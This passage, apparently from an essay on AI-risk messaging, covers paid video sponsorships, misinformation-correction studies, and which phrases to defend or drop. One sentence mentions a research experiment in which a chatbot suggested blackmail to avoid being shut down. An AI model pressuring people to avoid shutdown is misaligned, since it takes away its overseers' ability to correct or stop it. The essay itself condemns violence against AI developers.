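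Wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. But Sacks's claim is about ordinary people, and the timing doesn't fit it well. Nearly all of the rise in concern that Pew recorded came by 2023, before the big push to pay video makers. The arrival of ChatGPT explains that rise at least as well as the open letters that donors may have helped produce.

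No published experiment seems to have tested how the word "doomer" affects an audience. It could make people dismiss a warning, or it could just signal which side the speaker is on.

### Paid messengers on both sides

AI safety groups pay video makers because the groups' own channels have small audiences. The Inquirer reports that videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show *SciShow* got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

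The industry's side has more money for politics. Leading the Future started with over $100 million, and in November 2025 its advocacy arm, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for national AI rules. Companies such as Google and Microsoft also pay creators to promote their AI products.

A paid message is easier to attack as manipulation, even if it is true. Hank Green of *SciShow* took ControlAI's sponsorship, though he said he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He wants his viewers to hear several opinions, which is a respectable reason to accept, but they should know who paid for each one. Video makers also have an incentive to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, whose videos cover AI risk, had little success with one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. He found a detail in the research paper that let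 him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video got 10 million views. A campaign that sponsors videos should check the titles as carefully as the scripts, because it will share the blame for both.

### What corrections achieve

Corrections usually weaken a false belief but don't remove it entirely. In 2017, Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues pooled experiments with 6,878 participants, some of whom read a correction after reading false information. Corrections reduced belief in the false claim by more than one standard deviation. But people who had read both the claim and the correction still believed the claim more than people who had never seen it, by at least 0.75 standard deviations.

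Most of those experiments used invented events that nobody had a stake in, so a campaign should expect its own corrections to work less well. Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy reviewed 65 studies in 2018 and found that corrections had a much weaker effect on political misinformation (a correlation of 0.15) than on misinformation in general (0.35). A later review by Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original error, so a campaign has good reason to correct its own mistakes before its opponents do.

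A false belief is harder to remove if nothing replaces it. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read about a warehouse fire that seemed to involve paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Many still blamed these for the fire after learning that the closet had been empty. They did this much less often if they also read about another cause, such as arson. The denials "We didn't cause the attack" and "we don't want to ban all AI" likewise offer nothing to replace the false belief, and people may also forget the "don't" in the second.

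*The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a guide by 22 researchers, recommends stating the true claim first, then mentioning the false one once, explaining why it is wrong, and ending with the true claim again. The evidence for the order itself is weak. In experiments published in 2021, Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the fact or the myth came first. The better argument is practical, since headline writers and impatient readers often take only the first sentence. An invented reply to people who say that the book justifies attacks might be:

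> Only governments acting together can stop superintelligence. Our warning doesn't justify attacking the people who build AI, though some people say it does. Killing people is wrong, and other companies would carry on building. We want a treaty that stops all of them.

A deliberate caricature deserves an answer too, even though the answer won't change the mind of the person who made it. In 2019 Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch reported experiments in which people heard someone argue against vaccination. The argument did the most damage when nobody replied. Giving the facts reduced the damage, and so did exposing the rhetorical trick.

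Mowshowitz collects examples of one such trick, in which people taunt that anyone who truly expected extinction would turn to violence, so those who condemn violence must be cowards or frauds. The trick is to assume that violence would help and that only violence proves sincerity. The people posting these taunts were mocking the warnings, but the suspect's document contained the same reasoning. According to the criminal complaint, he wrote that he had to "lead by example" to show that he was "fully sincere".

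### Defending, restating or dropping a phrase

A phrase is worth defending if it is accurate and most people who hear it take it roughly as the speaker meant it. Mowshowitz considers "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" worth defending for people who believe it, because it describes a cause and an effect without calling anyone a criminal. If phrases had to be dropped because a violent person had read them, few warnings about deadly dangers could be kept. A takeaway test could separately check whether most people understand the phrase as intended, and should also ask whether they think it justifies violence.

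If honest readers keep misreading a message in the same way, the campaign should reword it without changing the claim. The book's title, for example, could use "superintelligence" instead of "it". The campaign doesn't have to concede anything to critics who attacked the claim itself.

Speakers should drop some phrases even if they believe them. Mowshowitz wants people to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that the companies "brought this on themselves". "Murderer" is usually inaccurate, because it implies intent to kill. It is also dangerous in a way that a forecast about AI risk isn't, because most people think it is right to use force to stop a murderer. Someone who already believes the forecast needs only one more step to justify an attack.

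Withdrawing a phrase takes a long time to have an effect, as Drexler found when he gave up on "grey goo". Yudkowsky once used an example involving nuclear weapons in unprepared remarks about how a treaty might be enforced. He later wrote, "I recant and apologize for that phrasing and example", but people still accuse him of proposing to nuke data centers. A speaker who withdraws a phrase should therefore say publicly what was wrong with it and offer a replacement that is just as easy to repeat.
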